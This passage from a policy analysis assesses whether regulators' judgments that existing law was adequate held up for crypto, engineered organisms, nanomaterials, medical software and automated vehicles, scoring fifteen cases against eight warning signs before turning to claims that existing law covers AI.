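FinCEN, the IRS and the CFTC could each answer a limited question without deciding what a token was for every purpose. FinCEN could treat an exchange as a money transmitter because it did the same job, taking money from one person and sending value to another, whatever form the value took. The IRS could tax the gain when someone sold a token for more than it cost. The CFTC could prove that McDonnell had defrauded his customers without asking whether they expected a profit from other people's efforts.

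The duties also fell on people who could carry them out. An exchange can check a customer's passport, and an investor can add up gains, though the work is tedious. Sanctions on Tornado Cash were different because nobody could make the program comply with them. Under the SEC's reading, a token's status could depend on promises its makers had given years earlier, and an exchange that listed hundreds of tokens had to judge each token's status.

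Companies also had less reason to fight the narrower judgments. Registering with FinCEN was a nuisance for an exchange but let it keep its business model. The SEC's reading might have forced the exchange to stop listing most of its tokens or to separate its trading business from the custody of customers' assets.

But the narrower judgments lasted partly because the agencies claimed so little authority in making them. The CFTC's chairman told the Senate in February 2018 that no federal regulator had general oversight of platforms where people bought and sold virtual currency. His agency could sue over fraud, but it could not make those platforms hold capital, report their trades or protect themselves from hackers. FTX's American affiliate had registered with FinCEN as a money services business, but that registration did not require it to keep customers' tokens separate from its own.

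## Judgments that largely held: biotechnology, nanomaterials and medical software

Some less famous judgments that existing rules were adequate have mostly held. They concern genetically engineered organisms, materials made of extremely small particles, and software that helps diagnose disease.

### The Coordinated Framework

In the 1970s scientists learned to move genes between unrelated organisms. Congress considered several bills on the products of this technique but passed none, and in 1984 a White House working group began to examine whether the laws for conventionally bred products were enough. The group concluded in the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) that existing laws were adequate "for the most part" and that agencies could use powers they already had to write extra rules for certain microbes.

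The group reasoned that old laws could protect the public sooner than a new one, and that no single statute would suit products as different as drugs and crops. It also expected that agencies or Congress would have to make changes later. This was a more cautious judgment than Greenspan's on derivatives.

Three agencies got most of the work: the FDA, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA).

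| Agency | Old law | How the law reaches an engineered organism |
|---|---|---|
| USDA | Plant pest law of 1957, now part of the Plant Protection Act of 2000 | A plant that contains DNA from a plant pest counts as a possible pest |
| EPA | Pesticide law | An insecticide that a plant makes inside itself counts as a pesticide |
| EPA | Toxic Substances Control Act | A new microbe counts as a new chemical |
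| FDA | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Food from the organism must be safe, and DNA inserted into an animal counts as an animal drug |

Some of these readings stretched the wording of the law. The law defines a plant pest as an organism that can injure plants, which would not ordinarily include a crop such as a tomato. But most early developers used *Agrobacterium*, a bacterium that causes tumours in plants, to insert genes. In 1987 the USDA decided to treat a plant made this way as a possible pest until its developer showed otherwise. The developer needed a permit to move the plant between states or grow it outdoors, and from 1993 could petition the department to stop regulating it.

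### Taco shells and salmon

An engineered maize called StarLink was the framework's first serious test. StarLink makes its own insecticide, a protein called Cry9C, so it needed the EPA's approval as a pesticide. The protein can survive cooking and, like some allergens, is hard to digest, so the EPA could not rule out that it would cause allergies. In 1998 the agency allowed farmers to grow StarLink only for animal feed and industrial uses, and made the manufacturer responsible for keeping the grain out of human food.

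That was very hard to do, because grain companies mix the harvests of many farms and pollen drifts between fields. In September 2000 groups opposed to biotechnology paid for tests that found StarLink DNA in Kraft taco shells. Segarra and Rawson (2001), in *StarLink™ Corn Controversy*, report that the FDA then recalled more than 300 products. StarLink made up less than half a per cent of American maize, but early estimates of what its owner, Aventis, would spend buying back that year's crop ranged from $60 million to $100 million.

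The CDC, the federal public health agency, identified 28 people who appeared to have had allergic reactions after eating maize products. None of their blood samples showed signs of an allergy to Cry9C. The test was not conclusive, because researchers had no blood from anyone with a known Cry9C allergy to check it against. The EPA's *White Paper Concerning Dietary Exposure to Cry9C Protein Produced by StarLink® Corn* (2008) estimates that high-end exposure to the protein fell from 57 micrograms per person per day in 2000 to 0.007 in 2006.

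Pesticide law therefore covered StarLink, and regulators were effective at removing it from the food supply once they knew about the problem. But the requirement to keep it separate from food did not suit the way the grain trade worked, and campaigners discovered the breach. In 2001 the EPA said it would no longer approve engineered crops for animal feed alone.

The FDA interpreted existing law more boldly for genetically engineered animals. AquaBounty gave Atlantic salmon a growth hormone gene from another salmon species so they would reach market size in about half the usual time. In 2009 the FDA announced that it would regulate such inserted DNA as an animal drug, because it was meant to affect the structure or function of the animal's body. The agency had earlier tried to apply the same part of the drug definition to nicotine. The FDA approved the salmon in 2015, about 20 years after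 AquaBounty first approached the agency.

Fishing and environmental groups sued. In December 2019 Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in San Francisco, held that drug law covered engineered animals. Eleven months later he held that the FDA had not properly examined what would happen if the salmon escaped and established themselves in the wild. He ordered the agency to redo that analysis but left the approval in place. AquaBounty, short of money, stopped farming fish in December 2024. The FDA's reading of the law has survived, but the agency has approved only a handful of engineered animals for food.

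### Crops outside the "plant pest" rules

Under the USDA's reading, its authority depended on how developers made their plants, and some used methods it did not cover. In 2011 the department agreed that it had no authority over a herbicide-tolerant lawn grass, because its developer, Scotts, had shot the new genes into the plant's cells on tiny metal particles and used no DNA from a plant pest. In 2016 it reached the same conclusion about a slow-browning mushroom that a Penn State researcher had made with CRISPR, a tool for editing an organism's own genes.

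Plant pest law also covers only some kinds of harm. Opponents of a herbicide-tolerant alfalfa argued that it would cross with organic alfalfa and lead farmers to spray more herbicide. In *Center for Food Safety v. Vilsack* (2013), a federal appeals court held that neither harm made the crop a plant pest, so the USDA could not keep restricting it. The EPA could still regulate the herbicide, but organic farmers whose crops were contaminated had to rely mainly on private lawsuits.

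The USDA had a possible remedy in its power over noxious weeds, which Congress had widened in 2000 and which covers plants that harm public health or the environment. The department's inspector general told it in 2005 to use this power for engineered plants, and found in 2015 that it still had not done so. The USDA proposed a rule in 2008, received more than 88,000 comments and withdrew it in 2015. It tried again in January 2017, warning that some harmful plants "may entirely escape regulation", and withdrew that proposal ten months later. Its final rule, issued in 2020, left out the noxious-weed power and exempted plants that conventional breeding could have produced.

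On December 2, 2024, Judge James Donato of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the 2020 rule in his *Order re Summary Judgment*. He agreed with the USDA that the statute let it choose whether to use its power over weeds. But he found that the department had not explained why it no longer worried about the problems it had described in 2017, and that it had ignored a 2002 scientific study that rejected the assumption that all conventionally bred crops carry acceptable risks. Developers had already used the rule's exemptions for at least 99 plants, and Donato let those plants remain exempt.

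The ruling restored the older rules, mostly the same ones that had let the grass and the mushroom through. APHIS, the USDA branch that runs the programme, restarted its permits and its "Am I Regulated" process, in which a developer asks whether the rules apply. The department corrected the published regulations to match in June 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026), the older rules remain in force while APHIS considers revising them. The process is still in use. Bergeson's *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (2026) reports that the USDA announced a petition to deregulate another engineered maize on November 9, 2026.

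In May 2026 the USDA invited comments on whether to keep separate rules for engineered plants and microbes. Its *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) states that decades of reviews have found no distinct set of risks in these organisms. The Weed Science Society of America's comment, *Request for information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), urges the department to keep the separate rules at least until its general plant pest programme has a comparable scientific process.

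The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that a 2001 law on genetically modified organisms covered gene-edited plants, which meant years of review for most of them. The EU has now adopted a separate regulation with faster approvals for such plants, according to *EU passes gene editing regulation* (Davies, 2026).

### Scoring the framework

The 1986 judgment easily passed the ten-year test, but that means little because the ten years ended in June 1996, the year farmers first planted engineered crops on a large scale. Forty years is a better test, and over that period the judgment held with amendment. Courts have accepted the agencies' main readings of the old statutes, no one has shown that an approved crop caused serious illness, and the statutes remain the basis for regulation. Congress and the agencies have changed them several times, most notably in the Plant Protection Act.

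The National Academies' *Preparing for Future Products of Biotechnology* (2017), a report by the main scientific advisers to the US government, is less reassuring about the future. It concluded that the framework was flexible enough to cover a wide range of products but might leave some gaps. Even where an agency had jurisdiction, the statute might require it to prove that a product was dangerous before acting. Almost none of the statutes gave agencies adequate powers to monitor products after they went on sale. The committee also expected many more products, including engineered pets, toys and cosmetics, and doubted that the agencies had enough staff to review them.

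These are weaknesses in fit, visibility, enforcement capacity and the burden of proof, and the last may be the most important. The National Academies point out that when nobody has enough data to show that a product is safe or dangerous, the outcome often depends on what the law presumes. The EPA could restrict StarLink despite its uncertainty because pesticide law required evidence of safety before sale.

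### Nanomaterials and the weight of a particle

A nanomaterial is made of particles roughly 1 to 100 nanometres across, compared with about 80,000 nanometres for the width of a human hair. Manufacturers use such particles in sunscreens, paints and medicines. The same substance can behave differently at this scale, so a safety test on coarse particles may not apply to fine ones.

An FDA task force on nanotechnology concluded in July 2007 that the agency's powers were generally sufficient for products it had to approve before sale, such as drugs. It was less confident about cosmetics, because companies could sell them without giving the agency safety data. In June 2008 the European Commission found that EU law covered the risks of nanomaterials "in principle", although some rules might need changes. The European Parliament rejected this conclusion in April 2009. It pointed out that the laws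 contained no provisions specific to nanomaterials and wanted companies to supply safety data before selling nanomaterials.

The Parliament's strongest argument concerned REACH, the EU's main chemicals law. REACH requires a company to register a substance if it makes or imports at least one tonne a year, and to supply more safety data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Weight is a reasonable proxy for exposure to ordinary chemicals, but chemical reactions happen at a particle's surface, and small particles have much more surface area for their weight.

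Grinding particles 1,000 nanometres wide into particles 10 nanometres wide increases their total surface area a hundredfold. A company that makes 900 kilograms of the fine powder a year does not have to register it, even though the powder has as much surface area as 90 tonnes of the coarse one. Surface area is also an incomplete measure of danger, since a particle's shape and coating matter too.

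REACH's second weakness was that a company selling a substance in both coarse and fine forms could register it once and submit tests on the coarse form only. By February 2012, companies had marked the substance as a nanomaterial in only seven of many thousands of registrations. France decided this was too little information and made companies report any nanomaterial they handled in quantities of at least 100 grams a year.

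The Commission amended the technical annexes to REACH in December 2018, effective January 1, 2020. Companies must now describe the size, shape and surface of each nanoform, or group of similar nanoforms, that they register, and show that their safety data apply to it. The one-tonne threshold still applies, so the amendment fixed the second weakness better than the first.

The Commission was right that existing EU laws could serve as the base for regulating nanomaterials, though they needed amending, as the Parliament had said. For example, the EU had already added rules on nanomaterials to its cosmetics law in 2009. The FDA's judgment also held for products that need approval. Its worry about cosmetics was justified, and in 2022 Congress required manufacturers to keep evidence that their cosmetics are safe and to report serious reactions.

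### Medical software that keeps changing

Under American law, a medical device can be a machine or "similar or related article" intended to diagnose or treat disease. Software can meet that definition, and in September 2013 the FDA said it would apply device law to mobile apps that could endanger patients if they malfunctioned. Nathan Cortez criticised the agency's long reliance on informal policy in this field, but few people disputed that the statute covered such software.

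Congress designed the device rules in 1976 for equipment that rarely changed. A manufacturer generally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, but software companies may want to release improvements every few weeks.

In 2017 the FDA began testing a different approach, called pre-certification. It would assess a company's general methods for writing, testing and monitoring software, and then review its products more lightly. The FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) describes how existing law limited the pilot. The agency enrolled only nine companies, because asking ten or more for the same information would have required White House approval. It could not make those nine supply anything beyond what the law already required. It also had to use an approval route under which any special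 conditions for one company's product would apply to similar products from other manufacturers.

The FDA concluded that the approach was "not practical to implement" under its current powers and that a new system would need legislation. *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, published by RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, reports that at least one expert had warned the agency about this early on. The pilot also gave some support to the old system, because the FDA found that judging the company could not replace checks on how well a particular device worked on patients, at least for riskier products.

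In December 2022 Congress solved part of the problem with a short amendment, though it did not create pre-certification. A manufacturer can now submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without another review.

Suppose a company sells software that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and wants to retrain it twice a year on images from more hospitals. Its plan would describe the retraining, set out a test that each new version must pass, and assess the risks. The test might require the software to find at least 90 per cent of collapsed lungs in a fixed set of images, and to do no worse than before on women or older patients. The company could send only versions that pass straight to hospitals, and would need a new review if it wanted the software to detect cancer as well.

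The plan suits a learning system because the FDA approves the limits within which the software may change. It works only if the manufacturer can predict the kinds of change it will want and measure whether those changes are safe. Overall, the FDA's 2013 judgment held, with amendment.

### Human cloning

The FDA's claim of authority over human cloning has also lasted, but hardly anyone has tested it. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, and a Chicago physicist soon said he would clone people. The FDA responded in 1998 that anyone who tried would need its permission under the rules for medical products. Congress never passed a law on human cloning, so these rules serve as a national ban in practice, as The Regulatory Review's *New Technology Will Raise New Legal Questions* explains.

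Nobody with a workable cloning method has challenged the FDA in court. If someone did, the agency might have trouble explaining how a cloned embryo is a medical product. Its powers also mainly concern safety and effectiveness, so if cloning became safe, it would have little basis for refusing permission on ethical grounds. The legal scholars Walter Johnson and Lucille Tournas, whose work The Regulatory Review summarises, argue that the major questions doctrine now threatens claims of authority like this one. The FDA's judgment technically held, but like the governments that declined to regulate weather modification, the agency has never had to deal with the technology in use.

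### Why these judgments lasted

The FDA, the EPA and the USDA already employed scientists who reviewed drugs, pesticides and crops. These scientists had to learn new biology, but the agencies did not have to build an inspection system from scratch. By contrast, no federal agency in the 1990s regularly examined the insurers' affiliates that dealt in derivatives.

Many of the products also needed approval before sale, which made companies produce safety data and gave regulators time to read it. This advantage is lost if an agency lets products stay on the market while it postpones the reviews, as the FDA did with e-cigarettes. The nanomaterials case shows the difference approval makes most clearly, since the FDA worried mainly about products that could be sold without it.

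Regulators could identify the product and its maker, which helped. Aventis could tell the EPA how many acres of StarLink farmers had planted, and millers could test a truckload of grain for the protein. But Aventis could not trace the 1999 harvest, which had already moved too far through the grain trade.

Finally, officials could correct a poor fit without replacing the whole law. The change plans for medical software and the new REACH annexes each dealt with a specific defect. But corrections were often slow. The Commission took more than ten years to amend the annexes, and the USDA has been trying to rewrite its crop rules since 2004.

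These features do not guarantee success. The FAA had expert staff, approval before flight and identifiable aircraft, but its certificates fitted small drones badly. Requiring approval before sale can also keep useful products off the market, and AquaBounty's long wait for approval may be an example.

### How much the lack of a disaster proves

Critics argue that the good record may reflect harmless technology more than good law. If engineered maize was never likely to make people ill, almost any rules would have appeared to work. Forty years without a disaster is also weak evidence about rare events. The record is just about compatible with a constant risk of 7 per cent a year, or one disaster every 14 years on average, because that risk would still leave about a 5 per cent chance of forty years without one (0.93⁴⁰).

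Regulators may also have missed harm because they were not looking for it. Campaigners arranged the StarLink tests, and the National Academies found that agencies generally had weak powers to monitor products after sale. Other harm was easy to see, but no agency was clearly responsible for it. Many farmers who planted herbicide-tolerant crops relied on a single weedkiller, and resistant weeds spread across much of the country. The USDA did not treat this as a plant pest risk, and for years the EPA did little to prevent it.

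Medical software has injured people too. Between 1985 and 1987, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, partly because of software errors, and several died. Device law covered the machine, but hospitals did not have to report such accidents to the FDA. In 1990, Congress required them to report deaths and serious injuries.

Defenders of the framework can point to more than the absence of a disaster. Companies tested each crop before selling it, and hundreds of millions of people have eaten these crops. In 2016 a National Academies committee compared disease trends in North America, where engineered foods are common, with those in western Europe, where they are rare, and found no sign that the foods had caused illness. This is good evidence about the safety of engineered maize and soybeans, but less relevant to organisms designed to survive and spread in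 the wild. The National Academies warned in 2017 that as such products become less like existing ones, regulators will have fewer familiar organisms to compare them with.

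## Which warning signs were visible before a judgment failed

The reasons a judgment failed usually look obvious afterward, but officials need signs they can see when they make the judgment. The FAA, for example, granted its first drone exemptions seven years after its 2007 notice, too late for them to serve as a warning.

### Eight candidate signs

Each sign below has a yes-or-no rule, so two people reading the same documents should usually agree on whether it was present. A sign counts only if someone could have learned of it from public sources by the date of the judgment.

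- **Route:** officials named a law, but not the duty under it that would control the main harm critics had raised, or not the body that would enforce that duty.
- **Data:** no law or survey gave the agency regular information about the harm, or the agency had turned down a proposal to collect it.
- **Exemptions:** most businesses that used the technology legally did so with permission to depart from the ordinary rules.
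- **Agencies:** public bodies or their senior officials had openly disagreed about who had power over the problem.
- **Auditor:** an audit office, inspector general or scientific academy outside the agency had reported that existing law left the harm uncontrolled.
- **Self-policing:** the officials' case depended on companies' voluntary promises or on companies checking each other.
- **Trigger:** a duty applied, or was possible to meet, only if the product had a technical feature that the new technology removes or that its makers can change.
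- **Severity:** officials or critics had warned that one failure could spread between companies, kill many people at once or be impossible to reverse.

The table applies these rules to fifteen judgments. It leaves out judgments too recent to score, such as the FCC's on AI-generated voices. It also leaves out the FDA's judgment on human cloning, because nobody has used that technology. "Later" marks a sign that appeared only after the judgment and so does not count.

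| Judgment | Route | Data | Exemptions | Agencies | Auditor | Self-policing | Trigger | Severity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio law let Commerce assign wavelengths (1923) | – | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | Failed |
| Existing oversight was enough for swaps (1998) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Failed |
| FTC enforcement was enough for online privacy (2001) | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | – | Failed |
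| Aircraft certificates suited commercial drones (2007) | – | Yes | Later | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | Failed |
| Antitrust law was enough for online platforms (2007) | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | Failed on enforcement in search |
| Drug law covered e-cigarettes (2009) | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | – | Failed |
| Tobacco law could control e-cigarettes (2016) | – | – | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | – | Failed, if the 2019 peak counts as serious harm |
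| Securities law protected crypto customers (2021) | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | Failed |
| Sanctions law covered Tornado Cash (2022) | – | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | Failed |
| Existing laws covered engineered organisms (1986) | – | – | – | – | Later | – | Yes | Yes | Held with amendment |
| EU law covered nanomaterials (2008) | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | Held with amendment |
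| Money-transmitter rules covered crypto exchanges (2013) | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | Held |
| Device law covered medical apps (2013) | – | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | Held with amendment |
| Tax rules for property covered tokens (2014) | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | – | Held with amendment |
| Commodity law covered virtual currencies (2015) | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | – | Held with amendment |

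The radio case has a "yes" for disagreement because the Attorney General had advised in 1912 that the Secretary lacked general power over radio. The crypto case has one because a CFTC commissioner publicly denied in August 2021 that the SEC had authority over crypto-assets that were commodities. The nanomaterials case has a "yes" for an auditor because Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering had recommended in 2004 that regulators treat nanoparticles as new substances. The 2016 tobacco rule counts as exempting a whole class because it let e-cigarettes already on sale stay on the market while their makers applied for permission.

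### Signs that separate the failures

Self-policing and disagreement between agencies each appear in three of the nine failures and in none of the six successes. Widespread exemptions and a missing route each appear in two failures and no successes. Five of the nine failures had at least one of these four signs.

If the signs were unrelated to the outcome, all five judgments that had them would be among the nine failures about 4 per cent of the time (126/3,003). That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because eight signs can form 255 different groups and it is easy to pick one that fits after seeing the outcomes. By chance, self-policing alone would match the outcomes as well as it does 18 per cent of the time. The 4 per cent also depends on one disputed entry. In 2013 the FDA chose not to enforce its device rules against many low-risk health apps, and counting that as an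 exemption would raise the figure to 17 per cent.

Self-policing is plausibly a warning sign because it tends to stop working when companies have the most to gain from ignoring it. Zenith stopped cooperating with Hoover when it wanted more broadcasting hours, and AIG's trading partners were lenient only while its credit rating was high.

Missing data appears in four of the nine failures and three of the six successes, so it does not separate the two groups. It seems to matter more when it is also unclear who is responsible for getting the data, as with swaps and crypto trading. The IRS could not see who owed tax on bitcoin either, but it was clearly responsible for collecting the tax, and it went to court for Coinbase's records.

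A trigger that depends on a changeable feature is also common in both groups, but it is a good guide to whether the law will need amending. None of the seven judgments with this warning sign held without a change to the rules. Three held because someone eventually amended the rules to correct the defect, as the European Commission did with its annexes on nanomaterials. The sign is most serious when the statute itself depends on the feature and nobody can comply, as with Tornado Cash's ownerless programs.

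Warnings of severe harm show how much is at stake, but not whether the law will work. In 1986, critics feared that engineered organisms would spread and could never be recalled, yet the framework for regulating them has lasted forty years. A report that finds a gap in the rules is not a reliable sign that they will fail either. GAO's report on derivatives and the Royal Society's on nanoparticles both identified a real gap, but the results differed, largely because European officials changed the rules on nanoparticles before anyone had shown serious harm.

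The number of warning signs is a poor guide to whether a judgment failed. Swaps had seven, but the other failures averaged 1.75, not much more than the successes' average of 1.3.

The list also misses two kinds of failure. It has no sign for whether judges have already rejected a similar reading. That was the best warning in the first e-cigarette case, because the Supreme Court had ruled against the FDA on cigarettes nine years earlier. It also has no sign for how long enforcement takes. Antitrust law for platforms shows none of the listed signs, yet a federal appeals court had remarked in the 2001 *Microsoft* case that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry". Adding both signs would be sensible, but they fit these cases partly because they were drawn from them.

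### A new case: automated vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets American safety standards for new cars but does not approve each model before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own cars comply. NHTSA tests some of them afterwards and can order a recall if a car has a dangerous defect.

In November 2015 Google asked NHTSA how it could certify a car with no steering wheel or pedals. The regulations defined a driver as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system", and nobody in Google's car would fit that description. On February 4, NHTSA (2016) agreed to treat the self-driving system as the driver. But it warned that this "does not end the inquiry or determine the result", because Google still had to show that the system met standards written for human drivers.

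Google often could not show that its car met the standards. The brake standard required a foot control, which NHTSA noted the self-driving system could not use. The rear visibility standard was more flexible, since the system could receive the view that a human driver gets from mirrors. However, NHTSA had no test for whether the system saw as much as a person would, and it would not accept that the car complied without one. The stability control test measured the angle of a steering wheel, which the car did not have. For most such problems, NHTSA told Google to seek an exemption while it considered changing the rules. It also declined Google's suggestion that standards mentioning a driver might not apply to a car without one.

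The next month the Volpe Center, the Transportation Department's research arm, published a review of all 63 safety standards. NHTSA's *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2018) reprints the main results. Volpe found that 32 of the standards could pose obstacles for cars that lacked driver controls or had novel layouts, but only two could for automated cars of conventional design.

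In September 2016 the US Department of Transportation issued a policy for automated vehicles. *DOT releases new policy providing guidance for automated vehicle regulations* (Brown, 2016) summarised it as finding "no specific legal barrier" to selling an automated car that met the existing standards and kept a conventional design. The judgment to assess is that the existing rules were adequate for such cars, although officials made it provisionally and listed new powers, such as approval before sale, that the department's safety agency, NHTSA, might need.

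The standards were too strict about pedals but, as NHTSA acknowledged in 2018, had no provisions on a car's ability to drive itself. A company could therefore sell a car with a steering wheel and self-driving software without passing any federal test of whether the software drove safely. To keep that software safe, NHTSA relied on recalls and on voluntary guidance that listed 12 aspects of safety for companies to consider and document. In slides from March 2019, NHTSA (2019) still called that guidance "central" to the department's approach.

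The 2016 policy has three of the eight signs. NHTSA had no regular data, because no federal rule made companies report crashes involving automated cars. It relied on self-policing, and many of its standards assumed a human driver, which the technology removes. Volpe does not count as an outside auditor because it belongs to the same department. The NTSB is an outside auditor, but its warning came in 2019, after an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona. It recommended that NHTSA make companies submit safety assessments.

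Going by the fifteen earlier cases, the trigger suggested that the rules would need amending, and self-policing suggested that the judgment would fail.

The rules did need amending. In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes, using its existing power to investigate defects. In March 2022 it adapted its crash-protection standards to cars without driver controls. For instance, a front-left seat with no steering wheel now has to protect its occupant as a passenger seat would. The rule did not change the standards for brakes, mirrors or lights.

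### Cruise and the limits of reporting

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash, partly because state officials said the company had withheld video of what happened. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November to change their software. Almost a year after the crash, NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for the incomplete reports. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

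The episode is evidence that a reporting duty is useful, because NHTSA could penalise Cruise for leaving out facts it had to disclose. But the quickest remedy came from the state, which could take away the licence it had given Cruise, while NHTSA had no licence to suspend.

### Scoring the 2016 policy

When the policy's ten years ended in September 2026, no court had rejected it and Congress had not replaced it. Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, reports far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have in the same cities. That comparison comes largely from Waymo's own researchers, but they publish their methods and use crash reports that the company must file.

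For fully automated cars of conventional design, the judgment therefore held with amendment. Self-policing was a warning sign that proved false, unless the good result was due to California's permits and the 2021 reporting order, which replaced part of the self-policing.

The score would be worse if the judgment included driver-assistance systems that need constant supervision. By April 2024, NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' misuse of Tesla's Autopilot apparently played a part. NHTSA opened its investigation in 2021, and Tesla issued a recall to strengthen the system's warnings more than two years later.

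### Cars without pedals in 2026

NHTSA was right in 2016 that cars without driver controls would need new rules, but it was slow to write them. A team it commissioned worked out how to adapt 12 of the standards (NHTSA 2020). In June 2026, more than ten years after its letter to Google, the agency proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles built only for automated driving (Popa 2026, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*).

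In the meantime manufacturers had to rely on exemptions, which generally cover at most 2,500 vehicles a year per company. NHTSA granted one in 2020 to Nuro, for a small delivery vehicle that carried no people. Amazon's Zoox received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car in July 2026, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026). Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) notes that manufacturers have long seen the exemption process as a roadblock.

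Unlike with commercial drones, exemptions never became the normal way to run a robotaxi, because companies could put their software in an ordinary car. This limited the harm from the delay, but it also meant that some robotaxis had a steering wheel mainly to satisfy the rules.

On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a few Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. It had certified that they met every applicable standard. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. The audit questions in NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) include how far Tesla had relied on a judgment that some standards did not apply. Google had suggested a similar approach in 2015. *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026) reports that Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, thinks the agency had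 made clear through the Zoox case that it expects companies to seek exemptions.

If Tesla's interpretation stands, the old standards will restrict such cars much less than NHTSA assumed. If not, about 1,000 vehicles may violate rules the department is already trying to change.

Officials have also begun to address how well the software drives. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the administration was developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. The Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda describes a plan to identify driving skills that NHTSA could assess with objective, repeatable tests. The first step is only to ask for public comment. Such tests are hard to design because a manufacturer could program a car to pass a known course. In 2018, NHTSA gave the example of a car that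 stops at the right places because it is programmed with the test schedule, not because it has detected a pedestrian.

Congress has been divided mainly over how far federal law should limit state rules. In February 2026 a House subcommittee voted 12 to 11 to approve the SELF DRIVE Act, which would set federal rules for automated vehicles and limit state and local ones. Debbie Dingell, a Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her support and voted against it (Smart Cities Dive 2026). The full committee later passed a broader vehicle bill without major provisions on automation, and a separate transport bill included a bipartisan section on automated commercial vehicles (Holland & Knight 2026). In July a California congressman introduced a bill to stop robotaxis from obstructing emergency crews (ABC7 San Francisco 2026).

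The Cruise case is a reason to be careful about limiting state powers. If a federal law had removed California's permits without giving NHTSA a similar power, no regulator could have suspended the service within weeks.

### How far fifteen cases can be trusted

Fourteen of the fifteen judgments are American, and quiet successes are scarce, as they are in any set of well-known cases. Recent judgments can enter the table only as failures, because a judgment from 2021 can already have failed but cannot yet have lasted ten years. Removing the two affected cases, securities law and Tornado Cash, raises the 4 per cent figure only to 5 but leaves just thirteen judgments.

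The more serious problem is that whoever fills in the table knows how each case ended. In Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski's 1995 experiment, *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, some participants had to decide whether a city should pay for flood protection, and three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. Others learned that the city had declined to pay and that a flood had followed, and most of them called the decision negligent. Warning people about hindsight made no significant difference.

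The same bias could easily affect the table. A reader who knows what happened to AIG will take GAO's 1994 report as a clear warning about insurers, though AIG was then a minor dealer. The same reader may dismiss equally serious warnings from 1986, knowing that engineered maize caused no epidemic. The test on automated vehicles also has this weakness, because its outcome was largely known before anyone applied the signs.

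Existing collections of cases do not solve these problems. The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001) traced 14 hazards, including asbestos, to the first credible warnings, which often came decades before regulators acted. But it mostly covered hazards that had proved real, so it cannot show how often similar warnings proved wrong.

No study seems to have followed up a random sample of adequacy judgments. *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005), by James Hammitt, Jonathan Wiener and colleagues, is a good model from a neighbouring field. It tested whether Europe regulated risks more strictly than the United States, a question previously debated using a few famous examples. The study drew 100 risks at random from a list of almost 3,000 and compared the rules for each year from 1970 to 2004. It found no significant difference overall,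 and only modest evidence that Europe had become relatively stricter since about 1990.

Researchers could do the same with refused petitions. When an American agency turns down a request for a new rule, as the SEC did with Coinbase, it usually has to give reasons, and a common one is that existing rules are enough. A random sample of refusals would include many that nobody remembers. One group of researchers could code the warning signs from documents that predate each refusal, and another could independently score what happened next.

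## Claims that existing law covers AI, and their record on everyday harms

Since 2023, officials in several countries have said that existing law covers AI. Most of these statements are too recent to judge, but agencies, courts and injured people have already applied old laws to AI. Those laws have worked much better against false advertising than against discrimination.

### A modest claim and a strong one

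In April 2023 four American agencies declared that "existing legal authorities apply to the use of automated systems", as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Federal Agencies Issue Joint Statement on Potential for Unlawful Bias and Discrimination* (2023) reported. They were the FTC, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Justice Department's civil rights division and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees lenders. In the CFPB's announcement (2023), FTC chair Lina Khan said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". The bureau had already warned lenders in 2022 that they had to explain why they refused someone a loan, even if they used a complex credit model.

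This is a modest claim about the law's reach, and few lawyers dispute it. An employer that discriminates against older applicants breaks the law whether a manager or a program screens them. The stronger claim, that no new law is needed, is true only if the old law also passes the tests of fit, visibility and enforcement capacity. The four agencies did not make that claim, so their statement is not strictly an adequacy judgment, although people often cite it as one.

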